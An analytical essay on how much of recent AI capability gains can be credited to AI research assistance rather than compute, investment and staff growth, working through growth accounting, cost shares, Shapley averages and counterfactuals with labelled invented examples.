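# Separating AI assistance from compute, investment and staff growth as causes of AI progress

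## The inputs to AI progress and the question of AI's own share

AI progress is improvement in what the best AI systems can do. The leading AI companies, usually called laboratories, produce it with computer chips, researchers and engineers, data, and the money to pay for them. Since 2025 they have also given a growing part of the work to AI systems. AI assistance is the AI research and engineering that AI systems do, whether they help a person or act on their own. It is hard to say how much of the recent progress AI assistance caused, because the other inputs grew steeply over the same years.

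Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a good case to study. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and the later model is much better. The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, the field's standard tests, into a single number. The older model scores 141.8 and the newer one 157.7, a gain of about 16 points. The field took almost two years to make a similar gain between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

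Anthropic kept hiring in the fifteen months between the two models. Its spending on compute (the field's word for computation) was also growing, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates the rate at about fourfold a year. Alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company launched Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs code on its own, whereas earlier chatbots only suggested snippets for an engineer to copy. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Compute, hiring and coding agents could each explain a good part of the 16 points. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, wrote in November 2026: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

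### How a laboratory makes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them. The model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then practises tasks and receives corrections or rewards (post-training). Before the final training run, which produces the model it releases, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, tests which ideas work and trains models that it never releases, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

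Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. An engineer writes the code. The laboratory trains a few small models with the new mix and a few without, and the researcher compares the results. If the new mix seems to help, the laboratory tests it again at a larger scale, since a gain in small models may disappear in big ones. If the gain holds, the new mix goes into the final training run alongside many other changes.

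Chips are used in this process in three ways. Training compute is the computation used in the final training run of a released model. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Experimental compute is used for research runs that do not directly produce a released model, such as training small models to test the new text mix. Research inference compute is used to run trained models that assist the laboratory's own research, as when Anthropic's chips run Claude Code for Anthropic's engineers.

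Developers spend less on the final training run than on the rest of their research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run accounted for about 10% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers, over roughly the following year. The final run's share of the computation performed is probably somewhat larger than its share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time.

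Tracking training compute alone can be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, against 137.6 for GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had the smaller final training run. Its total development probably took more compute, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An analyst with data only on final runs would have to credit the whole gain to better ideas, even though some of it came from the compute used to test those ideas.

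People and AI assistance are a combined input to AI progress. Anthropic divides model development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). It reports that Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude is still well behind people at choosing which problems deserve the effort. AI assistance therefore differs from adding more researchers of the usual kind, because it has made some steps much faster while leaving others nearly as slow as before.

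### From inputs to capability

Successful experiments raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a laboratory needs to reach a fixed level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In the paper's baseline model, capability depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and human researchers and existing AI both improve algorithmic efficiency. Extra chips can therefore raise capability immediately, through a bigger final training run, while researchers and AI assistance contribute mainly by improving methods, which takes longer.

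An elasticity measures how strongly an input affects an output. It is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. For example, if 1% more experimental compute, with the same staff, brought 0.4% more algorithmic improvement, the elasticity would be 0.4.

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency at the frontier directly, so researchers usually infer it from a residual, the growth in output that remains after accounting for measured growth in inputs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard shows frontier training compute growing fivefold a year and the top ECI score rising 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score rises roughly 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, fivefold growth accounts for about 10 points, leaving a residual of three or four. That residual includes the effects of better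 algorithms, better data, more researchers and AI assistance, as well as any error in the compute figures. The slope is also uncertain because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted across models can attribute to compute gains that came from better methods.

The last term is identification. A quantity is identified when the data, under stated assumptions, are consistent with only one value of it. If a laboratory always doubled its chips and its use of coding agents in the same months, chips alone or agents alone could explain its record of scores equally well, so the data would not identify either share.

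### How fast the inputs have grown

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ECI score | 14 points | since September 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4× | 2023 to late 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3× | recent trend | Epoch AI |
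| Total staff, frontier laboratories | 2–3× | 2023 to 2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |

The top ECI score rose by an average of about 11 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the 14 in the table describes the faster, later part of that period. The staff figure is the weakest of the set because it counts all employees, including salespeople, and percentage growth in headcount may have slowed since. OpenAI planned to grow from a little over 4,000 people to 8,000 during 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), and much of that hiring was for selling to businesses.

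Research inference compute, the input in dispute, is also the one with the least data. It has no row because no laboratory publishes a series for it. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on it and relied on one statement from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold as a share of its research compute in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether it ended at 1% or 30%.

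The timing of AI assistance is better known, at least at Anthropic. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Lines of code per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents started to work alone for longer stretches. February 2025 is therefore a reasonable date for the start of coding agents at the company, and the first half of 2026 for heavy use. Anthropic concedes that lines of code are a poor measure of research, but they show when the change happened.

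### Why the answer matters

The limits on growth that laboratories buy with chips are roughly foreseeable. Anthropic's compute bill reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If it grew fourfold a year for two more years, it would reach about $640 billion a year. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories have also been expanding their compute faster than the industry as a whole. They can keep doing so only while other buyers still hold a large share of the chips. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and local opposition has already stopped some projects. If chips and hiring account for nearly all recent progress, progress should slow when the money, the power or the chip supply stops growing at this pace.

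AI assistance could behave differently from other inputs because a better model helps researchers find better algorithms, which make the next model better still. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration when the loop is strong enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The loop can be too weak for that, since good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress then still slows when the outside inputs stop growing, but later than it would have without AI assistance.

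Their test for the strong case multiplies three quantities: how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They set the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5 ECI points per 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. Each additional ECI point must then raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic staff reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The result is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even with a fourfold figure they think is very likely too high.

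I would not rely heavily on either number, and neither do they, because they expect the return per point to be rising. In a short note on the paper for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of its authors call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. Estimating how much of past progress AI assistance caused requires knowing nearly the same thing, so any error in explaining the last few years carries over into a forecast of the next few.

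Chips and AI assistance are not wholly separate causes. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, so some of the growth in compute results from AI capability, though not from AI doing research.

### Two neighbouring questions

Showing that progress has sped up does not establish what drives it. The ECI frontier began to rise faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). This was five months before Claude Code existed, so progress can accelerate for reasons other than coding agents. AI's share of the work could also grow every year while the trend stayed straight, if AI assistance exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

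METR published its investigation of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, and that Anthropic had removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

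If AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration, it caused a much smaller share of total progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, or about 38% of the total. This assumes AI assistance contributed nothing before October 2025; if it did contribute, its share of the total is higher. Steady growth in compute can account for much of the remaining progress without having caused any of the acceleration.

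Evidence that AI helps individual workers does not settle how much of AI progress is due to AI either. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a worker's or team's output on stated tasks, and the reported figures are large. In a May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times the unassisted level in October. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the company by the same factor. If half the time from idea to result is spent waiting for training runs, an assistant that reduced the other half to nothing would only double the pace.

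Uplift can also miss some of what AI contributes. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the measured performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed the experiments. A survey that asks employees how much faster they work may not capture research of that kind.

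## Growth accounting applied to AI research

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow published a method for dividing an economy's growth among its causes. He multiplied the growth of each input, labour and capital, by the share of national income that paid for it. The growth left over was the residual, which he put down to technical change in a broad sense:

growth in output = (labour's share × growth in labour) + (capital's share × growth in capital) + residual

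Suppose wages make up 70% of income and payments to capital make up 30%. If hours worked rise by 1%, the capital stock by 3% and output by 3%, then labour accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 0.9, leaving a residual of 1.4. The method needs only data on quantities and payments, which makes it attractive for AI, where outsiders have some figures on spending but can't run trials inside a laboratory.

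The earlier estimate of a residual of three or four ECI points a year used the simplest form of this method, with training compute as the only input. That form doesn't separate out the contribution of AI assistance, which comes mostly through better algorithms and is therefore counted in the residual. Cunningham and colleagues add a second stage that accounts for the residual as well.

### Two stages

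The first stage explains capability. It depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory gains as much from methods that need half the compute as from twice the chips. With the ECI as the measure of capability, the equation is:

rise in the index = 6.5 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the natural logarithm of the growth factor, which turns multiplication into addition. Tripling counts as 1.10, a fivefold increase as 1.61 and a tenfold increase as 2.30.

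The second stage explains algorithmic efficiency. Research effort is a single index that combines human researchers, experimental compute and research inference compute. More effort brings faster discovery, while each discovery leaves harder ones for later. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, these two forces combine into one number, the return to research:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = return to research × growth in research effort

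Cunningham and colleagues use a return of about 1, which comes from setting both growth rates at threefold a year. Its value doesn't affect how credit is divided, because it multiplies the contribution of every research input equally. If AI assistance supplies a fifth of the growth in research effort, it supplies a fifth of the growth in efficiency. Multiplying that fifth by efficiency's share of capability growth gives AI's share of capability growth.

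### Why a cost share can stand in for an elasticity

To combine a laboratory's inputs into one measure of research effort, an analyst needs the elasticity of effort with respect to each input. Nobody has measured these elasticities inside a frontier laboratory. Solow's method instead uses each input's cost share, its fraction of total spending, which equals the elasticity if the laboratory buys its research as cheaply as it can.

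1. Compare the last dollar spent on each input. If a dollar of chips added more research than a dollar of salary, the laboratory could move money from salaries to chips and get the same research for less. At the lowest cost, the last dollar adds the same amount everywhere. Each input's price is therefore proportional to its marginal product, the research that one more unit adds.
2. Multiply both sides by the quantity bought. Spending on an input is then proportional to its marginal product times its quantity.
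3. Divide by the total for all inputs. The left side becomes the input's cost share. The right side becomes marginal product times quantity, as a fraction of the same sum over all inputs.
4. Assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles research effort. A standard result, Euler's theorem, then makes that sum equal to research effort itself. The right side is now marginal product × quantity ÷ research effort, which is the definition of the elasticity.

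The last assumption, that doubling every input doubles research effort, doesn't restrict the analysis here because research effort is an index without natural units. If doubling every input less than doubles the rate of discovery, the difference shows up in the return to research.

A laboratory that spends 30% of its research budget on staff can check the result by intuition. Hiring 1% more people adds 0.3% to the budget. Since every dollar buys the same research at the margin, the new people add 0.3% to research effort. Adding up all the inputs gives:

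growth in research effort = sum over inputs of (cost share × growth in the input)

Estimated growth in research input depends on the weight given to each input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts annual log growth at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold) if he counts staff alone, and at about 1.15 (3.2-fold) if he gives experimental compute two-thirds of the weight. Neither figure includes research inference compute.

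For the compute part of that second figure, Tadepalli uses growth in spending, which differs from growth in quantity whenever prices change. Growth in total research spending is the share-weighted growth in input prices plus the share-weighted growth in input quantities, and the quantity part is the growth in research effort. An analyst can therefore also measure growth in research effort by subtracting the share-weighted growth in input prices from the growth in total spending, without counting chips or researchers.

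For instance, suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its research budget on staff and 70% on compute, and the budget quadruples in a year. If wages rise by 10% and the price of compute falls by 25%, the combined price index falls by about 16%, so research effort grows about 4.75-fold.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable price index. Cunningham and colleagues found no ready-made one that fits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and researchers do not. AI assistance is also hard to price. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The price of an hour of agent work is therefore probably falling faster than the price of the chips it runs on, so the measured quantity of AI assistance depends on which of the two prices an analyst uses.

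### The term for AI assistance

AI assistance can grow because a laboratory runs more of it or because the models improve. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a number of effective researchers, equal to the quantity of research inference compute times a quality factor that rises with the index. Its contribution is then:

cost share of research inference × (growth in research inference compute + quality exponent × rise in the index)

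The quality exponent converts index points into an equivalent amount of extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 0.15 to 0.3, so a one-point gain in the index has the same effect as running 16 to 35% more copies of the old model.

They derive the range from a trade-off between training a model for longer and letting it compute for longer on each task. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied techniques such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. For most language tasks, they expected that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of about 10 and recover the lost performance by using 10 to 100 times as much compute per use. A factor of 10 in training compute (2.30 in logs) is worth 6.5 × 2.30, or 15 index points. Those 15 points are therefore worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in quantity (2.30 to 4.61 in logs),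 so one point is worth 0.15 to 0.31.

A later comparison from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, gives a result in the same range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that, on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (chunks of text) as the larger model to reach the same score, about 1.6 million compared with 111,000.

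The exponent is still the least certain number in the formula. It combines results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. Villalobos and Atkinson also saw a limit to the original trade-off. They thought that combinations of techniques could usually save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, beyond which extra copies of a weaker model stop helping. Tadepalli likewise objects to any formula that lets quantity replace quality without limit, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he models the share of research tasks that AI can do at all separately from how cheaply it does them. An exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 probably undervalues a new model that makes a task possible for the first time.

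### An illustrative year

No laboratory publishes its cost shares, so this example uses invented figures to show the method. In one year, staff and experimental compute both triple, research inference compute grows tenfold, and the index rises 15 points.

| Component | Cost share | Growth (log) | Contribution to research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30% | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Experimental compute | 65% | 1.10 | 0.71 |
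| Research inference, quantity | 5% | 2.30 | 0.12 |
| Research inference, quality | 5% | 2.25 to 4.5 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.27 to 1.38 |

AI assistance contributes 0.23 to 0.34 to the growth in research effort, or 18 to 25% of the total. It contributes this much with a twentieth of the budget because, after adjusting for quality, it grows four to six times as fast as the other inputs.

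If training compute grows fivefold (a natural log of 1.61) and algorithmic efficiency threefold (1.10), efficiency accounts for 1.10 of the total 2.71, or 41% of the growth in capability. AI assistance's 18 to 25% share of efficiency growth, multiplied by 41%, is then 7 to 10% of capability growth.

The 41% is in line with published estimates. Tadepalli collects three that put software's share of capability growth at 40 to 52%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a very different output, the time professionals need to complete consulting, data-analysis and management tasks when helped by successive models. It attributes 56% of the time saved to more training compute and 44% to a residual for algorithms, which also includes the effect of users learning to work with the models.

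The example is internally inconsistent, however. Growth of 2.71 should raise the index by 6.5 × 2.71, or 17.6 points, but the example assumes 15. If the 15 points, the slope and the compute figure are all right, efficiency only doubled, its share of capability growth is 30%, and AI's share falls to between 5 and 7%. Published estimates of efficiency growth widen the range further. For recent frontier models, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold a year, for pre-training alone, to tenfold for the whole training process. With fivefold growth in training compute, AI assistance would then account for 6 to 14% of capability growth.

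Research inference's share of costs matters more than any of these. The next table varies that share and splits the rest of the budget between staff and experimental compute.

| Cost share of research inference | AI's share of research effort growth | AI's share of capability growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4–6% | 2% |
| 5% | 18–25% | 7–10% |
| 10% | 32–41% | 13–17% |
| 20% | 51–61% | 21–25% |

When the cost share is near 5%, each additional percentage point adds three to four points to AI's share of research effort growth. The last column can't exceed 41% because AI assistance enters this accounting only through algorithmic efficiency.

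### A cost share that moves

If research inference compute grows tenfold in a year while everything else triples, and relative prices stay the same, its share rises from 5% to about 15%. The usual remedy is to weight each input's growth by the average of its starting and final shares, which economists call a Törnqvist index. Here the average is 10%, and AI assistance accounts for 31 to 41% of the growth in research effort. If 5% was the final share instead, the average is 3.3% and AI assistance accounts for 12 to 17%. The 18 to 25% in the example is right only if 5% is the average share.

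The only public figure on this input suggests a much larger shift. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July post that launched the model, reports that internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months as a share of the company's research compute. The levels are unknown, but the share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%.

Suppose AI assistance went from 0.1% to 10% of research compute in half a year, and compute makes up 70% of research spending, so that the cost share of AI assistance rose from 0.07% to 7%. Suppose also that staff and total research compute kept growing at a threefold annual rate, and that the index rose 7.5 points over the same period. The estimated contribution of AI assistance then depends heavily on which cost share an analyst uses. With the share at the start of the period, AI assistance accounts for about 1% of the growth in research effort. With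 the share at the end, it accounts for about half, and with the average of the two, roughly a third.

Even the average is only a rough correction when a share changes this much. If the share rose by the same percentage every month, it was near its lowest value for most of the half year, and summing the monthly contributions attributes only 17 to 19% to AI. Monthly figures would settle this, but OpenAI has not published any.

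The result depends more on the share's missing level than on the method of averaging. Averaging attributes 4 to 5% of the growth in research effort to AI assistance if the share ended at 1% of research compute, and 70 to 74% if it ended at 30%. The unit also matters, because OpenAI reported that internal agentic token use had grown only about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI cautioned that such adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own.

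### Rationed chips and mistaken budgets

The cost-share result assumes that a laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants at the market price. In 2026 chips were scarce. OpenAI described "a compute-constrained world" in which demand for its models was outgrowing capacity. It was writing about serving customers, but a laboratory short of chips for customers is probably short of them for research too. A chip is then worth more to the laboratory than it costs, so the cost share of compute understates its elasticity.

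If every chip were worth twice its price, the correct weights in the example would be 18% for staff, 76% for experimental compute and 6% for research inference. AI's share of the growth in research effort would rise only from 18–25% to 21–28%, because the weight on experimental compute would rise as well.

A misjudgement about AI assistance alone would matter more. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a company does not minimise cost, its spending still reflects what it believes each input is worth. That belief may be wrong. Managers may pay for agents that do little for research because they want staff to learn to use them, or they may hold back agents that would have been worth the money. If the last dollar spent on research inference buys half as much research as the last dollar spent elsewhere, AI's share of the growth in research effort falls to between 10 and 14%. If it buys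 twice as much, the share is 30 to 40%. The company's accounts would look the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which is closer to the truth.

### Growth that has not settled

The return to research is constant only if algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for the past, when algorithmic progress was smooth, but do not expect it to hold if AI begins to accelerate research. METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen almost twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests that growth is no longer steady.

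The steady-growth formula then gets the timing of the gains wrong, because a sudden increase in research effort speeds up discovery at once but the additional discoveries take time to accumulate. Suppose a laboratory's efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, and AI assistance adds 0.23 to the annual growth of effort, as in the low case above. If the return to research is 1, the formula adds 0.23 to the growth of efficiency as well. But if 1% more effort speeds up discovery by 0.5% at a given level of technology, only about a quarter of that gain appears in the first year. Applying the formula to that year therefore gives roughly four times the gain that AI assistance has produced so far. The rest of the gain arrives later, when the formula may give too low a figure.

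### Methods that need more compute

The first stage assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations individually saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

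Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gap to two innovations whose benefit grows with scale. The first was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which current language models use. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became more demanding. The second was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. When the researchers extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023, the total gain was 3,360-fold, and these two innovations accounted for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. They estimate that progress over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold for a small training run.

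Some efficiency gains grow with scale, which undermines the residual as a measure of research. When a laboratory that already uses transformers buys more chips, its measured advantage over the older LSTM design grows, though nobody has discovered anything. The measured rate of progress also depends on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same refinement of the transformer. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

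Suppose half of the measured efficiency growth in the illustrative year came from scale in this way. Research would then account for 20% of capability growth instead of 41%, and AI assistance for 4 to 5%. The true split is hard to determine even in principle, because the gain required both the idea and the chips, and growth accounting has no rule for dividing a joint gain.

The size of the correction is uncertain for current models. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Their history also stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the scaling curves a quarter larger or smaller, the two innovations still received most of the credit, so the finding that scale matters looks more reliable than the 88% figure.

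Cunningham and colleagues accept that the simple formula is wrong and consider the extreme case, in which a new method helps only in a large enough training run. A burst of discoveries by AI agents would then leave capability almost unchanged until the supply of chips grew. But they suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected larger runs every year. With a fixed supply of chips, people and agents might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical residual comes from years of rapid growth in compute, so it offers little evidence of how much they would find.

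## What it means to credit a gain to AI assistance

Saying that AI assistance caused part of a gain means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the assistance. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, and two people who ask about "AI's share" may be imagining different ones. When a gain needs both chips and AI assistance, dividing the credit between them is as hard as dividing it between chips and a new idea when a gain needs both.

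An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A laboratory's capability index starts at 1. More compute alone would raise it to 2, and AI assistance alone would raise it to 1.5. With both, the index reaches 4.

| | Old level of compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 1 | 2 |
| AI assistance | 1.5 | 4 |

The laboratory's records contain only the 1 and the 4. An analyst has to estimate the other two figures.

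### Three counterfactuals

The simplest counterfactual removes AI assistance and holds everything else fixed, including staff, training compute and experimental compute. The chips that ran the agents sit idle. In the example, the index reaches 2 instead of 4, so AI assistance contributed 2.

A real laboratory that lost AI assistance wouldn't leave chips idle. Another counterfactual therefore removes AI assistance but lets the laboratory keep its budget and compensate by hiring people and buying compute. AI's contribution can't be larger here than when the spare money goes unspent, because the laboratory still has that option. If only a little AI assistance is removed, the contribution is close to zero, because a laboratory that minimises its costs gets as much research from the last dollar spent on experiments as from the last dollar spent on agents. Larger cuts slow research more because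 they also remove earlier dollars, which paid for tasks where agents are far cheaper than people. The result also depends on the time allowed for adjustment, since a laboratory can reassign chips much faster than it can hire hundreds of researchers.

The broadest counterfactual removes AI assistance together with the revenue and investment that AI products brought in. The laboratory would have no AI agents and fewer chips and staff.

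Suppose the index reaches 2.5 if the laboratory compensates, and 1.4 if it loses the money from AI products as well.

| What the counterfactual does | Index without AI assistance | AI's contribution | Share of the rise from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds all else fixed | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Lets the laboratory compensate | 2.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Also removes money from AI products | 1.4 | 2.6 | 87% |

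Each row suits a different practical question. A government considering a ban on agents in AI research would want the 50%, because it accounts for how laboratories would respond to the ban. The 67% is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how much agents contributed, given a laboratory's chips and staff. The 87% measures how far AI progress pays for itself, which includes much more than research done by AI.

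The phrase "without AI assistance" also needs a defined baseline. Growth accounting over one year compares the laboratory with a hypothetical one whose AI assistance stayed where it was at the start of that year. At Anthropic, that level was close to zero in early 2025 but substantial by the middle of 2026, so a one-year calculation starting then leaves out everything AI agents were already contributing.

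### Shares that don't add up to 100%

With all else fixed, AI assistance accounts for 67% of the rise in the example. Without the extra compute, the index would have reached 1.5, so by the same test compute contributed 2.5, or 83%. The two shares add up to 150%.

Both calculations are correct. Of the total rise of 3, compute alone accounts for 1 and AI assistance alone for 0.5. The remaining 1.5 appears only when the laboratory has both, perhaps because agents can prepare more experiments than the old chips could run. Removing either input loses this joint gain, so a test that removes each in turn counts it twice. Adding each input separately to the original laboratory leaves the joint gain out, so AI assistance gets 17% of the credit, compute gets 33%, and the other half goes unassigned.

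When inputs substitute for each other, the shares of the gain credited to them also add up to less than 100%. If the laboratory with both inputs reached only 2.2, removing AI assistance would lower that figure by 0.2 and removing the extra compute would lower it by 0.7. Together they would account for 75% of the rise.

Published estimates of AI's share of a gain are hard to interpret without a stated counterfactual. METR reportedly attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the acceleration would have disappeared without AI, all other causes together could still account for more than 20%.

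Growth accounting works in logarithms and assumes that inputs multiply, so its contributions add up exactly. This avoids the problem only when the assumption holds. Suppose the index with both inputs were 3 instead of 4. More compute would then double the index, and AI assistance would raise it by half, with or without the other input. AI's share of the logarithmic growth would be 37% in either order. With the index at 4, AI's share is 29% if the analyst adds AI assistance before compute and 50% if the analyst adds it afterwards.

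### The Shapley average

Adding the inputs one at a time always accounts for the full rise, but each input's share of the joint gain depends on the order. AI assistance contributes 0.5 if it is added first, raising the index from 1 to 1.5, but 2 if it is added last, raising the index from 2 to 4. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in bank forecasting.

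In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a group's winnings by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. With two inputs there are two orders, so AI assistance gets (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25 and compute gets (1 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 1.75. These add up to 3, so AI's share is 42%. Economists use the same average for growth. For example, *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) uses it to divide growth in output among capital, labour, energy and the technologies that improve each of them.

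The Shapley average is the only division that satisfies four conditions, which *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) sets out:

- The contributions add up to the total.
- Two inputs that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal credit.
- An input that never adds anything gets no credit.
- If the outcome is a sum of separate parts, an input's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts.

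These conditions are enough to derive the 1.25. The rise consists of 0.5 that needs only AI assistance, 1 that needs only compute, and 1.5 that needs both. AI assistance gets all of the 0.5 and none of the 1. The 1.5 disappears if either input is missing, so the equal-credit condition gives each input half of it, or 0.75. The total for AI assistance is therefore 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

The equal split is a convention, and no measurement could show that half is correct. Someone could reasonably divide the joint gain in proportion to spending instead, or credit it all to AI assistance because the chips were already there when the agents arrived. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), which uses the Shapley average to study the growth of services in 76 economies, likewise warns that its results are "not estimates of causal mechanisms".

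The result also changes with the list of inputs. Suppose an analyst splits compute into training compute and experimental compute, and the extra compute helps only if the laboratory has both kinds. The Shapley average then gives each of the three inputs exactly 1, and AI's share falls from 42% to 33%, even though the laboratory and its index are the same as before.

The average, 1.25 points, is often the wrong number for a forecast or a policy decision, because it matches neither the 2 points the laboratory would lose without AI assistance nor the 0.5 the original laboratory would have gained with it. Averaging also doesn't reduce the evidence needed, because it uses all four figures in the first table, including the two that nobody observed.

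### Freezing automation in 1950

Economists face the same question about earlier machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* how much of US productivity growth came from automation, and their answers range from zero to nearly all of it.

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a large set of tasks, each of which a firm can give to workers or to machines. The tasks are complements, so slow progress on a few of them holds back total output. They call these tasks weak links. In their main calculation, they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They want to explain total factor productivity, the residual in Solow's method, which grew by 1.2% a year in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023.

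A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing and adds nothing to growth. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that they improve faster by at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

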